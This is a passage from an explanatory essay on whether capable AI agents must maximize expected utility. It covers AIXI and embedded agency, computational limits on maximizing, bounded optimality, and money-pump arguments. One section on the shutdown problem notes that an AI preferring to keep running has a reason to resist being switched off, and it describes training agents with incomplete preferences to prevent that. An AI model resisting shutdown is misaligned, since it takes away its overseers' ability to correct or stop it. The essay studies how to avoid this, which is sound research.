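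Finally, Emmy has to reason about herself, and this can make it unclear what "the best action" means. Suppose she can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If she knows she will take the ten, the probability that she takes the five is 0. The standard formula for what would happen if she took the five divides by that probability, so it is undefined.

She could try to use proofs instead of probabilities. Suppose her program searches for a proof that taking the five leads to more money than taking the ten. If it finds one it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Now consider this sentence:

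If I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0.

If the program found a proof of this sentence, it would take the five and get 5. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. So the program can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the program therefore finds a proof of the sentence and takes the five.

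People have no trouble taking the ten, so the example doesn't show that embedded agents must choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant present it as an open problem about how to define choice for agents that can predict themselves. Until someone solves it, "always choose the action with the highest expected utility" is not a complete instruction for such an agent.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

AIXI has difficulty reasoning about itself because all of its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the same problem arises when two AIXIs meet. Each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment is not among either one's hypotheses.

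In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, proposed a solution called reflective AIXI. It expands AIXI's set of hypotheses to include machines that can consult a special oracle. Reflective AIXI is itself such a machine, so it can consider worlds that contain agents like itself.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) think highly of this approach, partly because a program can approximate the oracle with answers that eventually stop changing. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing time, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

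In a LessWrong post introducing his paper with Hutter, which has the same title, Wyeth (2025) reported finding no solid formal proof of the common belief that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent. The paper studies a more direct change, called "joint AIXI". Ordinary AIXI predicts observations and rewards but treats its own actions as free choices, while joint AIXI predicts the entire history, including its own actions, as if a single process had generated all of it.

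They found that joint AIXI's predictions can go wrong even in a simple world where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the reward is whatever it chose. A person would notice this rule almost immediately, but for some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident of it. The predictor's raw probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. But if we rescale them to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes.

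The negative result is about worst-case sequences of actions, which joint AIXI might never choose. Wyeth and Hutter therefore leave open whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further, with a theory for several agents. According to Genewein and colleagues, its agents can consider environments that contain other universal agents, which deals with both AIXI's absence from its own hypotheses and its inability to consider other AIXIs. Work on embedded versions has thus made progress on self-reference, but these versions still need an impractical amount of computation.

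### Impossible ideals and real approximations

AIXI itself is almost certainly physically impossible. The limits that Genewein and colleagues list include the most information that a finite region with finite energy can hold and the maximum speed of computation. A machine subject to these limits can't examine infinitely many programs.

The embedded agency problems don't rule out every expected utility maximizer. The workshop program is an embedded agent too. It is smaller than the world, its computer gives off heat, and anyone can unplug it or edit its table. It can still choose the best of its three machines every day, because maximizing expected utility requires only that an agent choose the best option according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs can leave out almost everything about the world. An agent can be a maximizer now even if someone could alter it later. The problems are more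 serious for a general agent, which would often face decisions where its own workings matter.

Defenders of the ideal can reply that real agents might come ever closer to AIXI, and there is some evidence for this. Hutter reports that an approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Genewein and colleagues write that some algorithms are guaranteed to get closer to AIXI with more computing power, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to improve steadily. They also suggest that training a very large model to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of how AIXI predicts, but they consider the theoretical case for this inconclusive.

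Leike and Hutter prove that computable agents can come as close as we like to AIXI's score. Their proof uses a table that stores what AIXI would do in every situation during its first k cycles. If rewards after cycle k count for little enough, an agent that follows the table scores almost as well as AIXI. But if each observation and reward together take up one byte, a table for 100 cycles would need about 10²⁴⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The proof also gives no practical way to fill them in.

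An agent can also earn nearly as much reward as AIXI without being nearly a maximizer. It could earn 99% of AIXI's reward and still choose inconsistently among some gambles, in the way Allais described, as long as those gambles were rare or had small stakes. On some universal machines, an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the best possible score. So even if AI systems keep getting closer to AIXI's performance, we would still have to check whether a single utility function fits their choices.

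## What a maximizer with limited computing power could be

AIXI considers infinitely many worlds, but an agent can run out of computing power even when it considers only finitely many. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* gives an example, adapted from Camara (2020), in which an insurance company has to decide which of 300 contracts to accept. The company knows what each contract pays in every state of the world, how probable each state is, and its own utility function, but it may still be unable to find the best combination of contracts.

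There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that scored 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about 2 × 10⁷² seconds to score them all, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

If the company cares only about expected profit, it doesn't need to score whole sets of contracts, because the expected profit of a set is the sum of the expected profits of its contracts. It can accept every contract that is profitable on average, which takes 300 comparisons. But if the company is risk-averse, each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last. Two contracts that both lose money in a bad wildfire season are then worse together than two that lose money in different circumstances, so the company can't judge either one without knowing which others it will accept.

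Both cases have the same number of combinations, so that number can't be what makes the second one hard. According to *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), perfect rationality is intractable when the set of options is both very large and unstructured. Values that simply add up are a kind of structure that allows a shortcut. We need to know which other utility functions allow one.

### Camara's theorem

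The economist Modibo Camara gives an answer. In Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, an outcome is a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 and 1, such as the income from each of n investments. The agent must be able to choose between any two lotteries over such lists. It must also be able to make any number of choices at once, one for each number on the list, where no choice limits the options in another. The main theorem is about agents that meet three conditions:

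- Rationality: the agent's choices always maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function u.
- Tractability: a computer could make the choices in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the description of the options.
- Symmetry: swapping two numbers on the list makes no difference to the agent.

Polynomial growth is a generous standard. If the time grows with the cube of the length, for example, doubling the length multiplies the time by eight. Scoring every combination still doesn't meet that standard, because each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the time.

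Camara proves that if P ≠ NP, a conjecture explained below, then an agent that meets all three conditions must have a utility function of the form

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

Conversely, if u has this form and is easy to compute, a computer can quickly find the best combination of separate choices by making each one as if the others didn't exist, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. For an investor who cares only about total income, f also has to be linear, so the investor must be indifferent to risk. If the investor is risk-averse, no efficient procedure can always maximize their expected utility.

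People often do treat related choices separately, which economists call narrow bracketing. Ellis and Freeman (2020), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, ran experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping. They found that narrow bracketing best described 73% of participants, while considering all the choices together best described 14%. Limited computing power is only one possible reason, and other economists have explained narrow bracketing by limited attention or as a form of self-control.

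### From fruit to logic puzzles

The proof shows that an efficient maximizer could also solve puzzles for which nobody knows an efficient method. In one of Camara's examples, a person can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, so their utility is 1 if they get any fruit and 0 otherwise. They can place two bets on the same coin toss, one to win an apple and one to win an orange. If they bet on heads for one and tails for the other, they are certain to get fruit. If they bet on heads for both, they have only a 50% chance, even though heads and tails are equally good choices for each bet on its own.

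With more possible states, choosing the bets becomes a logic puzzle. Let A and B be statements that can each be true or false, and suppose we want to satisfy as many of these conditions as possible:

1. A is true or B is true.
2. A is false or B is true.
3. A is false or B is false.

We now pick one condition at random. For the apple, the person can choose the ticket "A is true", which wins if we pick condition 1, or "A is false", which wins if we pick condition 2 or 3. For the orange, they can choose "B is true", which wins if we pick condition 1 or 2, or "B is false", which wins if we pick condition 3. The person gets fruit exactly when their tickets satisfy the condition we picked, so their expected utility is the share of conditions that the tickets satisfy. The best tickets are "A is false" and "B is true", which satisfy all three conditions.

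A program that efficiently maximized this person's expected utility for any number of fruits would therefore solve the puzzle efficiently for any number of statements. If P ≠ NP, no such program exists. Camara shows that a version of this construction works for every symmetric utility function that doesn't have the additive form.

### The conditions on the result

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that the two classes differ. Whether they do was still an open question in early December 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) calls it a "warmup" for the original problem. Computational Complexity's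 *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that it is still unknown whether a computer can count the solutions to NP problems in polynomial time, which is at least as hard as telling whether any exist.

Many utility functions aren't symmetric. Suppose someone has to choose between two cities and decide whether to buy each of 299 products. The value of a coat or a hammock depends on the city, but not on the other products. The person can find the best purchases for each city with 598 comparisons, then use one more to choose the city. Camara proves that without symmetry, an efficient maximizer's utility function must still have few interactions between choices, in a sense he calls Hadwiger separability. His proof assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP.

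The theorems also apply only to agents that must handle any number of choices. A program that faces one fixed list of problems could store the right answers, so the theorems don't rule out the workshop program with its three machines.

Even if hard cases are rare, an agent that settles for less in them isn't rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. Camara, in *Tractable Choice*, imagines a program that solves 99% of problems in a minute and needs a year for the rest. A busy agent could stop the program after a minute and settle for a worse choice, which Camara accepts may be perfectly reasonable.

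### Goals that an agent can state but not maximize

If P ≠ NP, then for some utility functions no agent can be an efficient, fully general maximizer, even if it knows every relevant probability. For example, the square root of total income takes one line to write down and almost no time to calculate for a given outcome, but finding the options with the highest expected value is hard. Armstrong excluded goals that are too complex to describe or consult, but this goal is too simple to fall under that exclusion.

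Paperclips raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent runs many factories and its utility is the number of clips, n. Utility then adds up across factories, so the agent can choose the best way to run each one separately. But an agent that considers every computable world possible needs a limit on its utility, and a limited function such as n / (n + 1,000,000) isn't a sum over factories. No limited function that treats all factories alike can be such a sum unless it ignores output, because if one factory's output adds a certain amount of utility, enough factories with the same output will exceed any limit.

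An agent could avoid this by giving each additional factory less weight, but then it would care more about clips from some factories than from others. So the limit that makes expected utility well defined can also make it intractable to maximize.

None of this refutes the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's version covers goals that are computationally feasible to work towards, and an agent can work towards making more paperclips without finding the best possible plan.

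### Approximations that break the axioms

A real agent may have to violate the expected utility axioms to get close to the best result. This is a problem for the reply that a real agent only has to approximate a maximizer.

Suppose we will draw one of 100 tickets, numbered 1 to 100. A person makes 98 bets, numbered 1 to 98, and places each either on the ticket with the same number or on tickets 99 and 100 together. Each winning bet pays 1, and the person wants to maximize the expected square root of their total winnings.

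| Method | Possible winnings | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet on 99 and 100 | 2% chance of 98 | 0.20 |
| Always bet on the bet's own number | 98% chance of 1 | 0.98 |
| Choose greedily | 99% chance of 1 | 0.99 |

An agent that treats each bet separately and likes winning will always bet on 99 and 100, because a 2% chance is better than a 1% chance. It gets about a fifth of the best possible result. With 9,998 bets and 10,000 tickets, it would get only about a fiftieth.

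The greedy method places the bets in order, counting those already placed and assuming that all later ones will win nothing. It puts the first bet on 99 and 100. Putting the second bet there too would increase the expected square root by 0.02 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.008, whereas putting it on its own number adds 0.01. The method therefore puts the second bet, and every later one, on its own number.

Camara proves that this problem applies to a large class of goals, including the square root of a total. Under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, any tractable agent that obeys the axioms will face some sets of choices in which its share of the best possible result shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows. The greedy method always gets at least half of the best possible result by giving earlier choices absolute priority over later ones, which violates the continuity axiom.

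An agent can also run both methods and take whichever result is better. It then never does worse than the agent that obeys the axioms, but no single utility function fits its choices, because in effect it switches utility functions from one set of options to another. The theorem shows that obeying the axioms can lead to much worse choices when an agent doesn't have time to find the best option. It doesn't show that violating them guarantees success.

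### The best program for a given machine

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian propose a standard that a limited agent can meet. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish two kinds of optimal agent:

- A perfectly rational agent behaves in the way that has the highest expected utility of all possible ways of behaving.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that has the highest expected utility of all the programs its machine can run.

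A chess program on an ordinary computer could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but under tournament rules it would run out of time long before it moved. A bounded-optimal program takes the time limit into account.

A machine with finite memory always has a best program, or several that tie for best, because only finitely many programs can run on it, as Russell explains in *Defining Intelligence*.

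For example, a mail-sorting machine has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Russell and Subramanian give figures for three procedures of different speed and quality, which we can treat as three ways of reading an address. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds. Each procedure's expected quality is then its quality multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time.

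| Procedure | Quality | Time needed | Expected quality | Expected quality at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Careful | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The medium procedure is best on the original machine, and the careful one is best on a machine twice as fast. Running several procedures in a row doesn't improve on either. The sorter doesn't have to calculate any of these figures. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem, and the program doesn't have to contain it.

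A bounded-optimal program can also violate the axioms. Suppose a trading program is meant to make as much money as possible, and only two versions fit on its machine. The first evaluates offers exactly and handles 60 an hour. The second ignores any outcome with a probability below 1%, which cuts its average profit per offer by 5% but lets it handle 100 an hour. The second version earns as much in an hour as the first would from 95 offers, so it is bounded-optimal.

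This version prefers a 2% chance of 1,000 to a certain 16. When both chances are cut to a quarter of what they were, it ignores the 0.5% chance of 1,000 and takes the 25% chance of 16. Independence requires the two choices to match, so no utility function over money fits both.

We might try to keep maximization by having the agent account for the time it spends thinking when it makes each decision. The statistician I. J. Good suggested something like this, and an agent that did it perfectly would think for exactly as long as was worthwhile. But working out how long to think also takes time, and Russell and Subramanian point out that this is often harder than the original problem. They therefore have whoever chooses the agent's program do the optimizing, rather than the agent itself.

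The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea, which they call resource rationality, to people. They look for the mental strategy that maximizes the expected utility of the resulting decision minus the value of the time and effort spent on it. For example, people who estimate an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. This can be a good strategy if further adjustment would take more effort than the extra accuracy is worth. But researchers need to measure the value of time and effort separately from the behaviour they are explaining. If they could choose it after seeing what people do, they could make almost any mistake look optimal, just as a suitable utility function over histories makes any behaviour look like maximization.

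### Armstrong's unlimited designer

Bounded optimality helps clarify what follows from one of Armstrong's arguments for the orthogonality thesis. He imagines asking a super-agent like AIXI, with some goal G, to use its vast intelligence to design the most effective AI for achieving G that could exist in our world. It doesn't matter that nobody could build the super-agent, because if it succeeds in the thought experiment, the agent it designs could exist.

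In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the super-agent looks for the bounded-optimal program for G. A designer with unlimited computing power could test every program that fits on the computer. With 8 megabytes of program memory, there are 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits.

The best program a machine can run might still be bad at G, just as the best chess program for a pocket calculator would still play badly. But for goals such as making paperclips, it is very plausible that some program on a large enough computer would be excellent, which is all Armstrong's argument requires.

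The thought experiment supports the claim that an agent could be excellent at achieving G. The any-goal objection also depends on that agent being a maximizer, which the thought experiment leaves open and Armstrong doesn't claim. The super-agent would choose a program for its results, and would have no reason to care whether the program's choices fit a utility function. If G were the expected square root of winnings over thousands of bets, the super-agent might well choose something like the greedy method over any program that obeyed the axioms.

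### How close is close enough

"Approximate maximizer" can refer to an agent that gets nearly the best results or to one whose choices nearly fit a utility function, and an agent can meet one description without meeting the other. The person who always bets on 99 and 100 exactly maximizes the expected number of wins, but does badly when results are scored by the square root of total winnings. The greedy bettor gets the best possible score on that measure in this case, but no continuous utility function fits the greedy method in general.

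Russell and Subramanian offer a looser standard for results. Roughly, a program is good enough if, on a machine k times as fast, it would do at least as well on complex problems as any program does on the original machine. They built a mail-sorting program that met this standard for a range of deadlines with k = 4. But the standard compares a program with the best one for its machine, which may not be close to a maximizer.

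We can adapt the earlier conditions for being a maximizer to the choices of an agent with limited computing power. One utility function, plus a short description of the agent's limits, should predict what it does in situations we didn't use to infer the function. Its choices should also tend to come closer to maximizing that function when it has more time. This second condition distinguishes an agent that is trying to maximize but lacks the time from one that is doing something else.

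A chess program that searches further ahead when it has more time meets both requirements fairly well. The greedy bettor fails the second because it does nothing with extra time once its procedure is finished. The trading program would meet the second requirement if it started counting small chances whenever offers came in slowly. If it ignored them no matter how much time it had, it would be a very good trader but would not even approximately maximize expected utility.

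## Whether avoiding exploitation forces agents to maximize expected utility

The trading program that ignores small chances earns more than its exact rival as long as nobody exploits the way it chooses. A trader who knew its rule could offer it a series of trades that it would accept one by one and that would leave it poorer whatever happened. Several writers on AI infer that very capable systems will avoid such losses, and that the only way to avoid them all is to maximize expected utility. If they are right, expected utility maximizers are likely and not just possible.

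### The argument

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a sure loss. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the idea to predict how AI systems would develop. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, expected them to strive to approximate rational economic behaviour. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, made a longer case for general readers. Bales reconstructs the reasoning roughly as follows:

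1. If an agent's preferences violate any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, someone could money-pump it.
2. Highly capable AI will not be open to money pumps, because they interfere with competence and developers work hard to make AI competent.
3. So the preferences of highly capable AI will satisfy all four axioms.
4. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, such an AI will choose as if it maximized expected utility.

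This coherence argument reaches a conclusion only about as-if maximizers. Yudkowsky adds the qualification that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if an AI is much more capable than we are, we may be unable to spot the cases where its choices are circular, so it would still look coherent to us.

### Three fruits and a penny

Suppose an agent prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry, and an apple to a banana, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and ten pennies.

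| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Pennies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and a penny | Cherry | 9 |
| 2 | Cherry and a penny | Banana | 8 |
| 3 | Banana and a penny | Apple | 7 |

Suppose an agent pays a penny to trade an apple for a cherry, another to trade the cherry for a banana, and a third to trade the banana for the apple. It ends with the apple it started with and three pennies fewer. No utility function over fruit can represent these preferences, because it would need u(cherry) > u(apple), u(banana) > u(cherry) and u(apple) > u(banana), which would make u(apple) greater than itself.

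This pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can see that it would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave it with an apple and seven pennies. It would rather keep the cherry, so it stops after one trade, having paid a penny for a fruit it prefers.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that a convincing pump must work on an agent that knows what is coming, because losing to someone who knows more than you need not be irrational. He therefore rearranges the offers. In terms of fruit, the agent has an apple, and a trader makes these offers in turn until it accepts one:

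1. Pay a penny and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a banana.
3. Swap the apple for a cherry.

If the agent reached the third offer, it would take the cherry. So at the second offer it is choosing between a banana and a cherry, and it would take the banana. At the first offer it is therefore choosing between a banana and an apple that costs a penny, and it pays the penny. It could have kept the apple for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson shows that, with a longer series of offers, such an agent could pay more than $1,000,000 to keep what it already had.

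### Which pump supports which axiom

Gustafsson looks for a money pump for each axiom. His arguments build on one another, so a gap in one can undermine the rest.

| Axiom | What happens to an agent that violates it | Other axioms the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | It trades between options it can't rank and ends up with a worse version of what it had | None |
| Transitivity | It pays to go round in a circle | Completeness |
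| Independence | It pays to change its plan before a chance event, then pays to change back | Completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | It pays a fixed price to avoid a risk, however small the risk is | All the others |

An agent that violates continuity faces only something close to a money pump. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and would pay the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on for ever smaller risks. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so there is no sure loss, though the payment may seem excessive. Bales concludes that the first premise of the argument is false, or at least that nobody has given good grounds for it.

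Bales doubts that capable AI would have to avoid this kind of payment. An AI that assigned infinite disvalue to infinite suffering would give up something finite to reduce the chance of it, but that doesn't make the AI easy to cheat. If a stranger promised it infinite value in return for £100, it would have to consider whether the stranger was lying and whether the £100 had a better use. Bales suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, or using an existing mathematical model that does without it.

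Thornley (2023) makes a broader complaint in *There are no coherence theorems*. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly prove that agents must maximize expected utility or risk choosing something worse than they could have had. Thornley, a philosopher, looked up the theorems and found none that proves this. Losses don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or in Savage's. Even *AI prediction case study 5*, which criticizes Omohundro, mistakenly describes von Neumann and Morgenstern as having proved that agents who don't maximize expected utility are exploitable.

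Yudkowsky thought the real proof was the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that a policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent needs to have them.

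Some results do prove that an agent would accept a sure loss, but they are about beliefs. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. If they are offered 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in exchange for one apple, they value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They therefore accept, and lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

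Attitudes to unknown probabilities can also make an agent exploitable. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, although one third is a natural estimate of the probability of each. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that, under very general conditions, a money pump exists for anyone sensitive to this kind of uncertainty. But an agent with perfectly consistent beliefs could still have incomplete preferences.

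### An egg and a wedding album

Completeness matters most, because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms all depend on it. An agent that has to choose between two options can still violate completeness. Thornley points out that an agent with no preference between them may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, which completeness rules out. If the agent is indifferent, adding a small bonus to one option makes the agent prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, it can still lack a preference after the bonus is added.

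If you have no preference between two pots of ten dollars because you are indifferent, you will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you might still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

The gap could cost an agent money over two trades. Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but can't rank either of them against B. If it has A, it may swap A for B and then B for A-minus, because it doesn't prefer what it gives up in either trade. It then has the egg again and is a dollar poorer.

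At each step the agent was also free to refuse. Under a rule Thornley proposes, an agent never chooses anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down, so an agent that has given up A for B will refuse A-minus and keep B. The philosopher Sami Petersen has defended a similar rule, under which an agent makes only choices that fit a plan it doesn't consider worse than any other available plan.

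An agent can always follow the rule without acting against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming. Suppose the rule excludes an option X because X is worse than A, which the agent turned down earlier, and the only option left is Y, which the agent likes even less than X. Y is then also worse than A by transitivity, so every option at this stage is worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would never have turned down A to get here.

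Gustafsson thinks that rational agents can't protect themselves in this way. Once A is gone, he argues, having turned it down is a sunk cost, and only the options that remain should matter. He would place the mistake at the first swap, which could leave the agent worse off and could not lead to anything it prefers. But *Money-Pump Arguments* also contains a pump for agents that take this precaution. Suppose an agent has the egg and a trader makes these offers, again until it accepts one:

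1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

The agent might accept or refuse the fourth offer. So if it refused the third, it might pay a dollar for an album it could have had for nothing, and it couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the album. A cautious agent would therefore accept the third offer. At the second offer, it is choosing between the album and an egg that costs $2. It can't rank these, so it might pay the $2. To avoid that risk, it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it already had.

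Thornley's rule also works here. The agent will not pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and it will not pay for the album after refusing to take it for free. It can therefore safely refuse the first offer and end up with either the egg or the album at no cost.

Their disagreement is therefore about whether an agent's choices may depend on options it no longer has. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and he may be right about that. But the coherence argument is meant to predict how AI will behave, and a programmer could have a system list the options it has refused and check the list before each trade. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how AI behaves, but he doesn't give an argument for this.

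An agent that follows the rule does not behave like an expected utility maximizer. Whether it will trade the album for the egg with a dollar less depends on whether it once turned down the egg, so its choices can't be predicted from a utility function over eggs, albums and money.

### Committees that gain by agreeing

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), which DragonGod cited, suggests that such an agent might work like a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee accepts a trade only if at least one member gains and no member loses. If one member cares about valuables and another about keepsakes, the committee will refuse to swap the egg for the album or the album for the egg.

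No series of trades can exploit this committee, because no member ever ends up worse off. Yet no single utility function describes its choices. If the committee were indifferent between the egg and the album, it would trade the egg for the album plus a dollar, but the member who cares about valuables would still object.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such a committee misses out on gains even if it never suffers a sure loss. To see how, suppose that a coin toss will determine which of two trades the committee can make:

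| Trade | Effect on the first member | Effect on the second member |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +3 | −1 |
| Tails | −1 | +3 |

Each trade harms one of its members, so the committee would refuse both, and each member would get 0. But if the members agree before the toss to accept whichever trade comes up, each expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1, so both prefer the agreement. Once they have made it, the committee chooses as if it were maximizing the sum of their utilities, so in effect it has completed its preferences.

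This is a better argument for completeness than the egg pump, because the agent prefers the agreement by its own standards. But the agent must keep the agreement after the toss, when one member would rather back out. To do that, it has to act on more than the options in front of it. Thornley's rule relies on the same ability, so the ability can help an agent either keep the gaps in its preferences or close them.

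The agreement also depends on the odds. If heads had a 90% chance, always accepting would give the second member 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6, so that member would refuse. The two might settle on accepting the heads trade only some of the time. A committee that made a new agreement for each set of opportunities would therefore weigh its members differently from one set to the next, and no single utility function would fit all its choices. To become a maximizer permanently, it would have to make one agreement that covered everything it might ever face.

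### Training agents to have gaps

Some researchers want AI systems to have incomplete preferences, because an AI that would rather keep running than shut down has a reason to resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where the length depends on when the agent shuts down.

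For example, suppose the agent's task is to collect coins. It should prefer a short history with two coins to a short history with one, but have no preference between either short history and a long one with three coins. No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant having equal utility, both short histories would have the same utility as the long one, and therefore as each other.

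Cullen and colleagues trained their agents in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. They used a reward that discourages an agent from favouring one length of history. A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose an agent plays four rounds, can't remember earlier rounds, and can make each round either short or long. It earns 1 for doing the task perfectly, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier round of the same length. If it always chooses long rounds, it earns

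1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44.

If it chooses at random each time, it expects to earn

1 + 0.95 + 0.9025 + 0.857 = 3.71.

The agent therefore does best by performing the task well in every round and leaving the length to chance.

The researchers scored the agents on neutrality (roughly, how evenly they randomize between lengths) and usefulness (roughly, how well they do the task given the length). The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both, so training can produce competent agents with gaps in their preferences, at least in small worlds. However, the reward was designed to produce these gaps, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training would leave them in place.

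The two scores also don't measure resistance to money pumps. An agent that picks at random whenever it has no preference might well trade the egg for the album and then trade the album back for the egg, ending up with a dollar less than it started with. To avoid this, it would also need something like Thornley's rule.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) is a theoretical treatment of the shutdown problem. It treats each act as a pair, a shutdown instruction and whatever else the machine does, and requires that preferences about either part not depend on preferences about the other. If designers come to want agents like these, they will spend some of their effort to improve AI on keeping its preferences incomplete.

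### Changing plans after a chance event

The trading program from earlier violates independence, and we can now work out how to exploit it with a money pump. It prefers a 2% chance of 1,000 to a certain 16, but it ignores any chance below 1%. Suppose it holds a ticket with a 25% chance of being valid, and a valid ticket gives a 2% chance of 1,000.

1. Before the program learns whether the ticket is valid, its overall chance of 1,000 is 0.5%, which it ignores. We offer to change the prize to a certain 16 if the ticket is valid. The program values this at 0.25 × 16 = 4, so it pays a penny for the change.
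2. If the ticket turns out to be valid, the program has a certain 16. We offer to change the prize back to a 2% chance of 1,000, which the program values at 20. It pays another penny.

The agent now has its original prize and two fewer pennies. If the ticket is not valid, the agent has lost one penny for nothing. Yudkowsky gives a similar money pump for people who make Allais's choices. They pay a penny to flip a switch before a coin toss and another penny to flip it back afterwards.

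*On The Independence Axiom* (2026) uses a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond to explain how an agent can violate independence and still avoid the pump. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and if its choices at each stage depend only on what can still happen. An agent can give up the second condition by choosing a plan at the start, taking every possibility into account, and then sticking to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute version of the trading program would switch to the certain 16 and keep it.

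An agent that looks ahead but doesn't stick to a plan can still lose money needlessly. Suppose the program starts with the certain 16 and foresees swapping it for the 2% chance once it learns that the ticket is valid. It might pay a penny now to have someone block the swap, though it could have kept the 16 for free by declining the swap. The essay's author first wrote that agents who foresee their own changes of mind are safe from money pumps, and added a correction after Thornley pointed out this kind of loss.

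Gustafsson rejects resolute choice because, once the ticket is valid, a resolute program has to turn down something it would now choose if the decision stood alone. Defenders of resolute choice reply that the agent's real preference was always about the whole plan, so it isn't acting against its preference. Even people who accept the money pump have to assume a good deal. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, one argument for a form of independence needs only minimal assumptions, but the forms strong enough for the standard theorem need notably stronger assumptions.

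### Caring about what did not happen

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, wrote the reply to DragonGod that called utility theory itself a mistake. He objected to the step in Yudkowsky's money pump where, after the coin lands, the person considers only the remaining possibilities. As far as he knew, every argument for utility relies on a step like this.

A thought experiment shows why an agent might go on caring. Someone who is very good at predicting your behaviour tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $50. If it lands tails, they give you $1 million, but only if they predict that you would have paid the $50 on heads. Suppose it lands heads. Paying now gets you nothing, since the tails case didn't happen. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

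0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $50 = $499,975,

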